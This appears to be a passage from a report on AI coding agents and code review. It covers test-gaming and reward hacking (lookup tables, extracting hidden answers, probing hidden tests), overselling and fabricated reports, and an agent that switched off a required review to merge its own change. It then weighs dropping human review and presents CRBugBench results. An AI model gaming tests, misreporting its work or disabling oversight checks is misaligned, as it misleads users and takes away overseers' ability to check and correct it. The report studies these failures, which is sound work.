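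Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, a gap of only 10 points, and was far more useful than the table. The search strategy discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

A reviewer would not need to read all 2,900 lines, which would take more than seven hours at 400 lines an hour. One screenful would show that the file contains a table of stored answers instead of a compiler. Despite its length, the table is a local failure, meaning that a reader can see the fault by looking in one place. The forced exits in OpenAI's training run and o3's tampering with the timer were also local failures.

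The disconnected database is a structural failure because the fault lies in how its parts fit together. A reviewer could check the JOIN and GROUP BY code line by line, find both correct, and still miss that the database has no shared record of which columns exist after a join. To notice this, the reviewer has to trace how one piece of code gets its information from another. The usual diff view makes this harder because it leaves out most of the unchanged code. If the agent submits each command as a separate pull request, the reviewer may never see the two pieces on screen together.

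A reviewer who understood databases might still find the fault in a minute by trying a query that combines two features. The right query is easy to think of in a small database, but much harder to choose when there are 780 pairs of features.

Zhao and colleagues classified the programs that agents had built and found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Many more programs had features that worked only in isolation or failed on unusual inputs. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from faults that a reviewer is likely to miss when reading a change piece by piece.

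Some faults consist entirely of missing code. Zhao and colleagues also tested a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. Its developers had worked towards GCC's "torture" tests, more than 900 demanding C programs, and it passed them all. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. The gap of 14.5 points was much smaller than the median of 55 for unsupervised agents on the same task, and the compiler handled combinations of features well. Nearly all of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that stores the word "hello" in a variable meant for a number. The torture tests check that valid programs run correctly, so they had never exposed the problem.

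At 400 lines an hour, reading that compiler once would take 465 hours, or nearly 12 working weeks. The reader would also have to notice which checks were missing.

### Is a structural failure cheating?

The agents that built disconnected databases may have been bad at building databases. Zhao and colleagues accept that these agents were not deliberately reward hacking, although elsewhere in the paper they treat any positive gap as a sign of gaming. Their results give the incompetence explanation some support. Weaker models had larger gaps, as they would if the agents were trying and failing. More demanding visible tests did not help on the C compiler, which suggests that the task was too hard for the agents.

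The SQL result is harder to explain by incompetence alone. Once the visible tests included combined queries, agents closed most of the gap, so they could build a better database than their first one. The specification had required combined queries all along, but the agents had left out required work that the tests did not check. Still, a failed test also shows an honest programmer where the code is wrong, so the improvement does not prove that the agents had known about the fault. Human programmers also write code to satisfy tests, and SpecBench reports no figure for the gap they would leave.

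Reward hacking means scoring well without doing what was wanted. It does not require intent, so the database counts, and a reviewer who approves it has the same problem whatever the cause. The cause matters more for predicting how later models will behave. If agents only lack skill, the failures should disappear as models improve, but if agents have learned from training that looking successful is enough, more skilled models may produce failures that are harder to spot.

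Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a case in which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt told Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one job and work on another, and to make the program interruptible at various points. The model added asynchronous versions of most of the functions, but the program kept using the old ones. The model did not build the interruptions or test anything. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. In its summary, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for backward compatibility.

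This structural failure occurred during ordinary maintenance work. A reviewer who read the new functions might have found nothing wrong with them, because the fault was that nothing else in the program called them. The diff would not have shown the lines that should have changed but didn't.

When Greenblatt asked how the program now worked, the model did not mention what was missing. When he asked directly whether it had carried out the conversion, it said that it had not. With other unfinished tasks, too, the model often reported that it was done, then said otherwise as soon as he asked whether it had followed all the instructions. Since the model could recognise the shortfall when asked, inability does not fully explain the misleading summary. It may still have overlooked the shortfall when it wrote the summary, and Greenblatt says that in many of his examples he cannot tell how much is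 misalignment and how much is lack of ability.

Greenblatt also noticed that the models avoided testing a program from end to end, even when he told them to. They tended to run narrow tests that were likely to pass, each covering a single part. He guesses that training had associated failed tests with low reward. An agent that tests its own work this way gives its reviewer much the same evidence as SpecBench's visible tests, and leaves combinations of parts untested.

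### Cheating on day-long tasks

Tests have also overstated the quality of agents' work on real projects. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' own tests on 38% of a set of issues. METR's staff then manually reviewed some of its changes and judged none fit to merge as written.

METR usually measures a task's size by how long it would take a skilled person, which avoids some of the problems with counting lines. For its first Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report* (2026), METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that agents had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on software tasks of more than eight hours. Cheating was much less common on shorter tasks. The 16% is a minimum because it includes only the cheating that METR's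 reviewers recognised.

METR's tasks are scored automatically and are often near the limit of what the agents can do, which encourages cheating, so we can't assume that 16% of large changes at software companies are fraudulent. But a company that gives an agent a day's work and accepts the result when the tests pass has created similar conditions.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model it had tested with its standard agent set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

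That second trick threatens SpecBench's method, because held-out tests are an independent check only if the agent can't access them.

Sol cheated often enough that METR could not determine how capable it was. METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Sol's time horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours, with a very wide margin of error, when it excluded the runs with cheating. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. The test results alone could not establish Sol's ability, because the estimate depended on which successes people judged to be real.

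Some cheating leaves nothing for a code reviewer to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested nine models from Anthropic and five Chinese developers on 20 hard tasks from large open-source projects such as Linux. Each task came from a problem that the project's programmers had since fixed. Gui removed the later versions of the code, blocked internet access and recorded what the agents did. Nearly every model looked for the official fix. They typically tried an honest solution first and, when that stalled, searched the project's history for later changes, then the internal storage where deleted versions can survive, and finally the rest of the disk. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest tasks.

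The agents found nothing because Gui had removed the answers. If an agent had found the real fix, it could have submitted it, and a reviewer would have seen correct code in the project's own style. Only the record of the agent's actions would have shown where the code came from.

Some of what Gui counts may be innocent. The most severe category includes queries about which software packages are installed on the machine, but a programmer might reasonably make the same query for one of the tasks, which was to repair how a video program links to an external library. The study is stronger evidence that models search for existing answers when they are stuck than it is of how often they do so.

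### Reports that look better than the work

Few people read all of a very large change, so many rely on the agent's summary of it. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study by the AI research organisation Transluce, examined how far users can trust those summaries. It covers 8,600 real coding sessions, some from the public collection SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff. The researchers used Claude Opus 5, a language model, to judge each session against detailed rules that they had revised after checking samples by hand.

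One behaviour they looked for was overselling, which they define as leading a reasonable user to believe the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. It counts only if the agent could easily have given an accurate report, for example by admitting it had not run the tests. The judge found overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. The two sets of sessions involved different models and different work, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

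Most of these cases were minor. In one, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working" although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The judge rated overselling as severe in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions, because either the consequences were serious or the conduct was flagrant. At that rate, a company running 1,000 sessions a week would have about 18 severe cases a week.

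The researchers tried to keep incompetence out of the severe category. The judge was not to rate a case as severe if the agent had some basis for its false belief, such as a misread log that led it to report success. Reporting a result with no source counted as fabrication. In one session, an agent was supposed to interview its user about how a product should work, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a specific choice for each question and saved them in a file of "decisions" for other agents to follow. The file would have looked normal to a reviewer. The user discovered the problem because they could not remember being asked anything.

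The study also measured what it calls monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens a check on its own work without permission. It found severe cases in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions. One agent opened a pull request in a project that required an approving review before any merge. The agent switched off the requirement, merged its change, and switched the requirement back on. The change then went live automatically, before anyone had a chance to read the code.

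These percentages are rough. A single user accounted for almost half of the severe evasion cases, possibly because that user's unusually explicit instructions about review gave the agents more rules to break. The judge had access only to the session, not the full codebase, so it could not always determine how much a skipped test mattered. The researchers also had trouble catching agents that misled by omission. A judge of this kind could easily miss an unused set of asynchronous functions if the summary were vague enough.

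Greenblatt had a similar problem with a summary that left out the most important point. Several agents had worked in parallel on improving a score, and he asked another model to describe their approaches and merge them. One approach was blatantly cheating. The model had recognized this and confirmed it when he asked, but its description did not flag it, and he had already spent time on the merged version. He later thought that reading the description closely would have revealed the cheating. He argues that models are improving faster at making their work look good than at doing the work, especially where results are hard to check.

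Greenblatt's experience is not typical. He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on very hard tasks with little supervision, and he expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary software. He gave about a 70% chance that the specific behaviours he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar problems would very likely persist in work that even experts find hard to check.

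Some later results fit the optimistic part of that forecast. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's digest of Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases on Anthropic's test, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and tested whether it would go beyond its permitted target when a task was difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model did so 0% of the time, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards.

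Those are large improvements in honesty and restraint, measured by the companies that trained the models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings. Neither test covers structural failures. A model could stay within its permitted target every time and still deliver a database whose features do not work together.

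## What is the case for no longer reading the code?

If a careful reviewer can approve a database whose features don't work together, the hours people spend reading code may do little to keep faulty code out. Some programmers and researchers now argue that people should stop reading most changes. They disagree about what should replace that reading, and much of the criticism they face has little to do with bugs.

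### Agents in place of reviewers

In *The End of Code Review*, Martin Monperrus of KTH in Stockholm makes the most sweeping case. He argues that agents can now meet every goal of code review more cheaply than people can, so companies should stop requiring human review of routine changes. A human reviewer mostly reads the changed lines, while an agent can also read the surrounding files, the tests, and the history of every function the change touches. When it finds a fault, it can write a fix and run the tests, and it doesn't get tired. Monperrus thinks agents can also teach, since they can explain any file on request, whereas a busy colleague can explain only the parts they know.

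Monperrus relies on other people's studies and reports no new experiment, and his evidence doesn't fully support his claim. Much of it comes from SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real faults in open-source Python projects. The best agents now resolve more than 80% of the tasks. But SWE-bench tests writing code rather than reviewing it, and it accepts any repair that passes the project's tests. Code can pass such tests and still not be fit to merge, as METR found with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Monperrus says researchers still need to compare agents directly with human reviewers on changes with known defects. Without that comparison, he writes, claims that agents are better or worse "rest on proxy evidence".

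He also argues that human review is no longer worth the time it takes. A human reviewer helps only by catching defects that the AI reviewer missed. As AI reviewers improve, they miss fewer defects, but a human review takes as long as ever. Suppose it takes half an hour and catches a defect that the AI missed in one change out of 50. Each extra catch then takes 25 hours of reading, which is worthwhile for a fault that would pay thousands of people the wrong salary but not for a misplaced button. If the AI improves so much that the person catches an extra defect in only one change out of 200, each catch takes 100 hours.

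Monperrus says most routine changes have already passed the break-even point, but his argument depends on how often people catch what agents miss, which he doesn't estimate. He may also overstate how much time review takes. He puts it at 10 to 15% of developers' working hours and cites the Google study by Sadowski and colleagues, but the three hours a week in that study are about 8% of a 40-hour week.

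Monperrus's case is stronger against the arrangement many companies have now, in which agents write the code and a person must approve every change. He calls it a dead end. The reviewer faces hundreds of plausible lines whose errors may show only when the program runs, and approves them because they look right and the tests pass. The review then delays the change without really checking it.

Waiting for a person to read every change can become impossible. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) reports that the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. Spending ten minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take 625 people reading code for eight hours a day.

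However, Monperrus cites a Microsoft paper from 2015, long before coding agents, for the claim that reviewers rubber-stamp agents' code. The newer work by Yu and colleagues doesn't establish that claim either. Monperrus's argument also shows only that human review is weak under these conditions, and AI review could be weak too.

A company can also escape the halfway state by producing less code. Ronacher (2026), in *The Final Bottleneck*, points out that when work arrives faster than people can process it, the backlog grows until they limit what comes in. The open-source project OpenClaw had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone it has not marked as trusted. A company could likewise cap what its agents submit, but it would lose some of the speed it bought them for.

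Reviewers would also cope better if changes were easier to read. Brian Houck of DX, a company that researches developer productivity, thinks teams have created much of the review burden themselves. He cites a 2016 Microsoft study of 911 developers in which only 26% said they always wrote a detailed description of the code they submitted. Descriptions and smaller changes would make each review easier, but they would not reduce the total amount of review work by much. Splitting a large change can also hide a structural failure.

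### From reading code to briefing agents

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has published a series of steps for handing more of a team's work to agents. By the third step, the team no longer asks whether somebody read the code. When a change turns out to be wrong, it asks what context the model lacked and how to supply it next time. For instance, an agent might write a program that sends reminders at 9 a.m. office time because nobody told it that the customers live in several countries. If a programmer adds that fact to the instructions every agent receives, instead of only correcting the line, they may prevent the same mistake in the next ten programs.

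Cherny places Anthropic on the third step and himself on the fourth. He relies on automated review throughout, and warns teams to make sure they can trust their checks before they move up a step.

This method works only after somebody has noticed a fault, and only if missing context caused it. Claude Opus 4.5 left Ryan Greenblatt's asynchronous conversion unfinished even though he had told it plainly what to do, so it's hard to see what context was missing.

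Dan Shapiro's *The Five Levels* describes a similar progression, but one that continues until no person sees the code. Shapiro writes that he has watched dozens of companies go through the same stages, which he compares to the official levels of driving automation. Willison (2026) summarises the stages in his post on *The Five Levels*. There are six, numbered from zero, and at level 0 the AI only completes snippets. At level 2 the programmer works alongside the model and still reads every line. At level 3 the model writes most of the code and the programmer becomes a full-time reviewer, which Monperrus calls a dead end. At level 4 the programmer manages specifications and plans. Level 5 is the "dark factory", named after a robot factory that can keep its lights off because robots don't need to see. At this level, people put specifications in and get software out.

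Willison met a team at StrongDM in which nobody ever looks at the code. The agents spend much of their effort testing the software, simulating the systems it connects to, and running demonstrations, while the people design this process. Some of the team had more than 20 years' experience with systems that have to be reliable, and Willison found what they had built very convincing. But he had seen a demonstration of a few months' work, which can't show how the software will hold up after years of changes. The failures in SpecBench are another reason for caution about software that has been checked only by tests.

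The Claude Code team is a larger example of a group that has given up most human reading. Claude writes about 90% of the product's own code. Osmani, Lunt and Wang argue that it is more precise to ask what could go wrong with a change, and which check would catch it, than to ask whether a human read the change. Between June and September 2026, the number of pull requests the team merged more than doubled, while the share it later reverted (undid) fell by more than 40%. If merges had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted 20% more changes in total. Reverts also count only the faults that somebody noticed. Even so, a fall of that size suggests that quality did not collapse. In a conversation that Willison published, team members said they still review critical changes by hand and rely more on automated review for the product's outer layers.

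### Who answers for unread code?

Osmani used to advise programmers to review every line that an AI wrote, but he withdraws that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026). He now thinks every change needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it, but that person can decide how closely to read the code.

People already trust a great deal of code they have never read. Hardly any programmers inspect the instructions a compiler produces, for example. But a compiler normally gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can test it thoroughly and then rely on it. Osmani accepts that language models cannot earn trust this way, because they may answer the same request differently each time. An AI reviewer has the same problem, although Monperrus calls agent reviews deterministic. The trust therefore has to come from the checks around the model. In Osmani's view, how soon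 a team can stop reading depends on how hard it is to check work that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss.

Osmani admits he isn't neutral, since he helps build a coding tool. He also discusses a post, seen by more than eight million people, in which an engineer two weeks into a job at a big company described spending the days pressing enter on code nobody reads. Osmani's explanation is that companies like this one have stopped reading code before building anything to replace human review.

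Ronacher doubts that people can separate owning code from understanding it. He argues that machines cannot carry responsibility, so people have to be able to understand what machines produce, and that he will remain the bottleneck as long as he is accountable for his software. He thinks this might change if software companies took over responsibility from their programmers, as factories did from individual weavers, though he says it is unclear how. Factories simply replaced bad cloth. That works because the customer loses little in the meantime, but replacing faulty software would not help patients whose medical records had leaked.

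Monperrus replies that automated tests already block releases without a named person responsible for each decision. But companies have mostly used those tests only to block changes, and a person still decides whether to approve a change. If an AI reviewer can approve changes itself, its mistakes can put faulty code into use.

The owner Osmani describes resembles a manager, who also answers for work they haven't read in full. But a manager can question the employee who did the work, and that employee has a reputation to lose. The owner of an agent's change may have nobody to question except the agent. If the owner approves dozens of changes a day without time to examine any of them, the company has someone to blame but little extra protection.

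### Understanding and skill

Rachel Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, agrees with Monperrus about dropping routine human review, but gives a different reason and disagrees about what to do instead. Laycock, the chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks companies have been using review to solve the wrong problems. By the time a pull request arrives, its author has already chosen a design and built it, and she wants colleagues to have the important conversation before that. She rejects the idea of replacing the human reviewer with an AI agent, because companies would then be speeding up a ceremony without asking why it exists.

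| Purpose of review | What Monperrus would use | What Laycock would use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding defects | AI reviewers that read the change and run the tests | Automated tests, code analysis and security scans |
| Passing on knowledge | Explanations that an agent writes on request | Programmers working through problems in pairs |
| Keeping the design coherent | Design documents and separate architecture reviews | Joint design sessions and automatic checks of design rules |
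| Cases that still need a person | High-risk, novel or legally regulated changes | Major design changes, sensitive security code, and anything the team is unsure about |

Laycock was answering Houck, who fears that teams will lose their shared understanding of what they have built. Houck argues that when an AI reviews a change, nobody learns anything from the review. He borrows the terms "cognitive debt" and "intent debt" from the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey for the growing gap between what a system does and what its owners understand about how and why it does it. The gap tends to cause problems during an outage or a redesign, when nobody remembers the reasoning behind the system. Houck expects it to grow through many small decisions to skip a review, each sensible on its own. He still wants AI to handle routine checks so that reviewers can spend more time on substance.

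Laycock agrees that the debt is real but doubts that mandatory pull requests do much to prevent it. The GitHub records give her some support, since reviewers there often leave no comments on the code, and a colleague who approves a change without comment may have learned little from it.

A team that follows her remedy could share an excellent understanding of its design and still be wrong about what its program does. A design session teaches people what the program is supposed to do, but an agent may build something else, as happened with SpecBench's databases.

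Monperrus concedes part of Houck's point. He writes that organisations that adopt agent review widely will need to invest in pairing, design discussions and mentoring to make up for the conversations they lose. Those activities also take time, which he doesn't subtract from the savings.

People who stop writing and reading code may also become worse at judging it. Agarwal and colleagues found this worry throughout the practitioners' writing they collected, including the question "How can you review what you do not yet know how to build?" Programmers learn to recognise faults by writing code, reading other people's, and getting careful comments on their own. If agents do the writing and most of the reviewing, people get less of this practice. They then miss more faults when they do review, which makes it more tempting to leave review to the agents.

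This loop is plausible, but Agarwal and colleagues recorded practitioners' opinions and did not measure skill. Some practitioners thought that reviewing agents' code had made them better at spotting subtle bugs. To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare how well people who learned to program with AI and people who learned without it find faults unaided. The success of StrongDM's dark factory is weak evidence about programmers who start their careers there, because people with two decades of experience helped to run it.

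### Why teams report opposite results

In the main part of their study, Agarwal and colleagues turned this argument into a theory of causes and effects. They gathered 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, drew a sample of 3,100 from those that were about code review, and had language models label the claims in them. The researchers then built the theory largely by hand. It has 26 constructs, which are factors such as how closely reviewers read, and 67 relationships between them. They settled on a direction for 64 of the relationships, such as "a heavier review load makes reviewers read less closely", and marked the other three as contested.

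Two of the contested relationships are the effects of fully automated review on code quality and on security. Some practitioners reported that AI reviewers catch real defects when they have enough context, including security holes that involve several files. Others reported that the tools miss the faults that matter, such as operations that interfere with each other under heavy use, and raise confident false alarms. The third is the effect of a team's review policy on how long changes wait. The theory explains this disagreement by differences in policy, since requiring human approval only for risky changes lets the rest through sooner, while requiring it for every change makes them all wait.

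Some of the other 64 relationships support Monperrus. According to the theory, a heavier load leads to shallower reading, and full automation lets more changes through in less time. But the theory also says that automated review weakens a team's sense of owning its code and makes its members share less knowledge, and Monperrus expects agents to handle both well. Reviewers who concentrate on intentions and overall design understand less of the code, even if they review carefully. This is a drawback of the higher steps described by Cherny and Shapiro, where people work mainly on plans and instructions.

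Even where there is agreement on the direction of a relationship, the relationship is still only a hypothesis. Agarwal and colleagues present the theory as something to test and warn that their sources over-represent vocal early adopters and companies with products to sell.

They conclude that the team, not the AI, determines whether code review gets better or worse. Most of the paths in their map run through how closely reviewers read and how skilled they are, and a team can influence both. Suppose two companies buy the same AI reviewer. One uses it to clear trivial problems and gives its engineers an extra hour to review the payment code. The other uses it to justify halving review time. Engineers at the two companies could then give opposite but accurate accounts of the tool.

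The conclusion probably gives teams too much credit. In the theory, the result also depends on how capable the AI reviewer is, and a team can choose a reviewer but usually can't do much to improve it. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (June 2026) also cites some contrary evidence from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as they went from low to high use of AI. Incidents per pull request rose to about 3.4 times their earlier level, and merges with no review rose by 31%. Teams with mature, disciplined practices fared no better than the rest. Faros sells products in this market, as Osmani notes, and the teams may have changed in other ways. But if the finding holds, teams will need new habits in addition to those that served them well before agents.

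### Projects with and without users

Much of the disagreement arises because people work on very different software. Osmani suggests asking how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will stay in use, and how many people need to understand it.

One of Osmani's examples is Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, runs 20 to 30 agents at once and ships about 40 pull requests a day. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans for the agents, has built an automatic gate that checks their work before it merges, and steps in when one gets stuck. He knows why each change exists because he planned it, and no colleague has to take over code they have never seen. Osmani thinks that if the tests are real, it's defensible to let AI review almost everything in a solo project without users, where a failure would take up only an afternoon of the author's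 time.

A payroll system is different because the employees who depend on it never agreed to the risk, and a fault may affect thousands of them before anyone notices. The engineer who has to repair it at night may never have seen the code, and whoever planned the change may have left the company. For important code in systems like this, Osmani wants a security check, plus review by two different AIs and by a person who knows the system.

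He considers the stage in between especially dangerous, because a project can gain users without its author noticing that anything has changed. Someone might write a small program to track their own spending, then lend it to a sports club, whose treasurer uses it for members' fees. The author keeps merging changes without reading them. When a member complains about a wrong charge, the author has to find the cause in months of code that nobody has read.

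## How many bugs do AI reviewers find?

Monperrus's case for dropping routine human review depends on how many bugs AI reviewers find. Several groups measured this in 2026, mostly by giving AI reviewers old code changes with known bugs. The best reviewers found between about a third and nearly three quarters of the bugs, and much of the difference comes from which bugs and models the groups chose.

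### What an AI reviewer does

An AI reviewer gets the proposed change, usually with its title and description. Many early tools got little else, so they could not check how the change affected the rest of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms when OpenAI also let it search the whole repository and run code.

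In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) recorded how ten models reviewed the same 1,000 changes. The agents usually began by looking at the change and the project's history. They spent about 75% of their steps reading and searching files, and only 8% running code. Each agent then listed its findings, most serious first.

AI reviewers can run code to check what they can't confirm by reading it. In one review, Claude Opus 5 identified a file that might be missing from the finished version of a program. It then installed the program's build tools and confirmed that the file was missing.

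Some AI reviewers divide the work among several agents. Anthropic's *Code Review* describes a commercial tool in which each agent looks for a different type of fault in the change and the code around it. The tool then checks the suspected faults against what the code does, removes duplicates, ranks the rest and attaches comments to the relevant lines. A review takes 20 minutes on average and costs $15 to $25. The tool leaves the decision to approve or block a change to the company.

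Designers also have to decide how confident an AI reviewer should be before it comments. Trębacz and colleagues want it to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the time needed to check the comment plus the expected loss from a false alarm. Suppose a comment has a 50% chance of being right, takes ten minutes to check, and wastes another 20 minutes if it is wrong. If a correct comment would save two hours of debugging, the expected gain is 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes. If it would save only five minutes, the expected loss is 17.5 minutes. OpenAI chose to miss somewhat more bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

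### A benchmark of confirmed bugs

Yang and colleagues published their 1,000 changes as a benchmark, CRBugBench, in October 2026. Many earlier benchmarks scored AI reviews by how closely they matched human reviewers' comments. But people make trivial comments and miss real bugs, so a good AI review could score badly. CRBugBench instead tests whether the AI finds a particular bug that people confirmed and fixed.

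Half of the bugs are ones that a human reviewer caught before the change was merged into the shared code. To find them, the researchers collected 1.4 million review discussions from popular open-source projects. They removed comments by bots or by the change's own author, as well as suggestions that people had rejected. They then took a sample from each project and used a language model to discard remarks about style, naming and other matters that weren't bugs.

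The other half are escaped bugs, which nobody caught in review and somebody reported after the merge. The researchers traced each bug back from the pull request that fixed it, using a method called SZZ (its inventors' initials). SZZ finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered or deleted. For example, suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders of £50 or more, but a programmer writes the rule as "more than £50". When someone corrects that line a year later, SZZ uses the project's history to find the pull request that introduced it.

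If somebody tidied a faulty line after the bug was introduced, SZZ wrongly identifies the tidying as the source of the bug. Yang and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.8 check whether each earlier change had introduced the bug, which removed more than a third of the candidates. They also checked 40 of the final bugs by hand and judged 37 to be real faults that a reviewer could have detected. If that sample is typical, about one task in 13 is flawed, so even an excellent reviewer might not score 100%.

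The agents received each repository as it stood before the change, without any later history. Nobody told them that the change contained a bug. Three language models from different companies then compared each finding with the known bug, and the majority decided whether the two matched. These judges agreed closely with the researchers on a sample of 40 reviews.

The main score is recall at five, the share of known bugs that appear among an agent's five top-ranked findings. A bug in sixth place does not count, since a busy programmer might not read that far. All the bugs are ordinary mistakes, so the scores do not measure how well the agents would detect code written to game a test.

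### Better recall, longer reviews

The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, included 71.9% of the bugs among its top five findings. Claude Opus 4.6, a model about five months older, found 47.7%. As expected, Opus 5 did better on the bugs that people had caught in review (79.6%) than on those that had escaped review (64.2%), because people had already shown that the caught bugs could be found by reading the change.

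| Model | Bugs caught in human review, top five findings | Escaped bugs, top five findings | All bugs, top finding only | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
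| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 37% | 3.1 | $0.62 |

Opus 5 was also fast, taking about ten minutes per review. A person reviewing 400 lines an hour would need almost half an hour for the median change in the benchmark, which altered 189 lines.

Much of the improvement since Opus 4.6 comes from reporting more findings: Opus 4.6 wrote about two per change, and Opus 5 writes about six. If only the top finding in each review counts, recall rose by six percentage points instead of 24. Opus 5 reports bugs that Opus 4.6 left out, but people reading its reviews have nearly three times as many findings to go through. CRBugBench does not measure how many of the extra findings are false alarms.

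AI reviewers did worse on a second benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), where the best caught only about a third of 174 known defects in Python projects. They used older models, including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, and simpler set-ups in which the model reviewed the change once or criticised and revised its own review. All the defects had reached the shared code before anyone fixed them, so the closest comparison is with CRBugBench's escaped bugs. GPT-5-mini found 33.4% of those, and 33.7% of the *CR-Bench-v2* defects with the better set-up. The match is this close partly by luck, but it suggests that the benchmarks agree fairly well and that newer models and easier bugs explain most of the difference in overall results.

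Both benchmarks use public code, which may inflate their scores because the later fixes could have been in a model's training data. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how much Claude Opus 5.5 had memorized about Django, a popular tool for building websites. When given descriptions of old problems, without any code, and asked to write the official fixes, the model reproduced 67% of the changed lines that it could not have copied from the description.

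This may affect CRBugBench less than the problems Shen and colleagues used, which came from the unusually well-known SWE-bench. But Yang and colleagues could delete the later history only from the repository, so a model might still remember it. They also restricted internet access, but Opus 5 still retrieved about 25 archived web pages during one review. An AI-assisted audit of the agents' actions found no cheating.

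### Private code and distant causes

Yang and colleagues also built 800 tasks from two private repositories at a large company, which the models could not have seen in training. The agents' scores fell by up to 25.5%. The models' unfamiliarity with the code may explain some of this drop, but the private repositories were also much larger, with more than 100,000 source files on average, compared with about 3,000 for the public ones.

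The bugs in the private repositories were also harder to recognise. From the changed lines alone, a reviewer could recognise 46.1% of the bugs in the public projects but only 22.8% of those in the private repositories, and the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or the program's behaviour when it ran. According to Yang and colleagues, this difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop in performance. Most of the drop therefore remains unexplained, and a reviewer's score on public projects may not hold for a company's own code.

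Yang and colleagues used a statistical model on the public tasks to estimate how each property of a change or bug affected the odds of detection, with the other properties held constant. The odds were 2.6 times as high for a bug visible in the changed lines as for one that needs wider knowledge. An agent that finds half of the bugs that need wider knowledge would therefore find about 72% of otherwise similar visible ones.

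Bugs were harder to find in longer changes. An increase of one standard deviation in a change's length, measured on a logarithmic scale, lowered the odds of detection by about 41%, which would reduce a 60% chance of finding a bug to 47%. Each additional kind of edit in a change, such as edits to tests or configuration files, lowered the odds by about 20%. The project's size and programming language made no clear difference once the other factors were accounted for.

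These results suggest that AI reviewers would struggle with structural failures like SpecBench's disconnected databases, which are large programs with a fault spread over several places. CRBugBench has too few changes close to that size to measure how much worse the reviewers would do.

Most of the bugs that agents missed were in files they had opened. Across six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of reviews but reported the bug in only 56.2%. In a change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition did something else, and every model approved it. In another review, Opus 5 used the faulty line as its example of correct code while checking the rest of the file.

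People also fall for misleading descriptions. But coding agents now write the descriptions and comments along with the code, and Transluce's study shows that agents sometimes oversell their work. A reviewer that treats those claims as evidence will make the same mistake as a user who relies on the agent's summary.

### The price of finding more

A company can pay for a more thorough review by having the model reason for longer. GPT-5.6 Luna found about 36% of the bugs at its lowest reasoning setting and 57% at its highest, which cost 23 times as much.

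Changing the prompt was a much cheaper way to improve recall. The standard prompt told the agents to report only important problems. Yang and colleagues tried one that asked for a more comprehensive list, again ranked by severity. This raised Claude Opus 4.8's recall at five by 5.8 percentage points and its cost by only 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 5.3 points at slightly lower cost.

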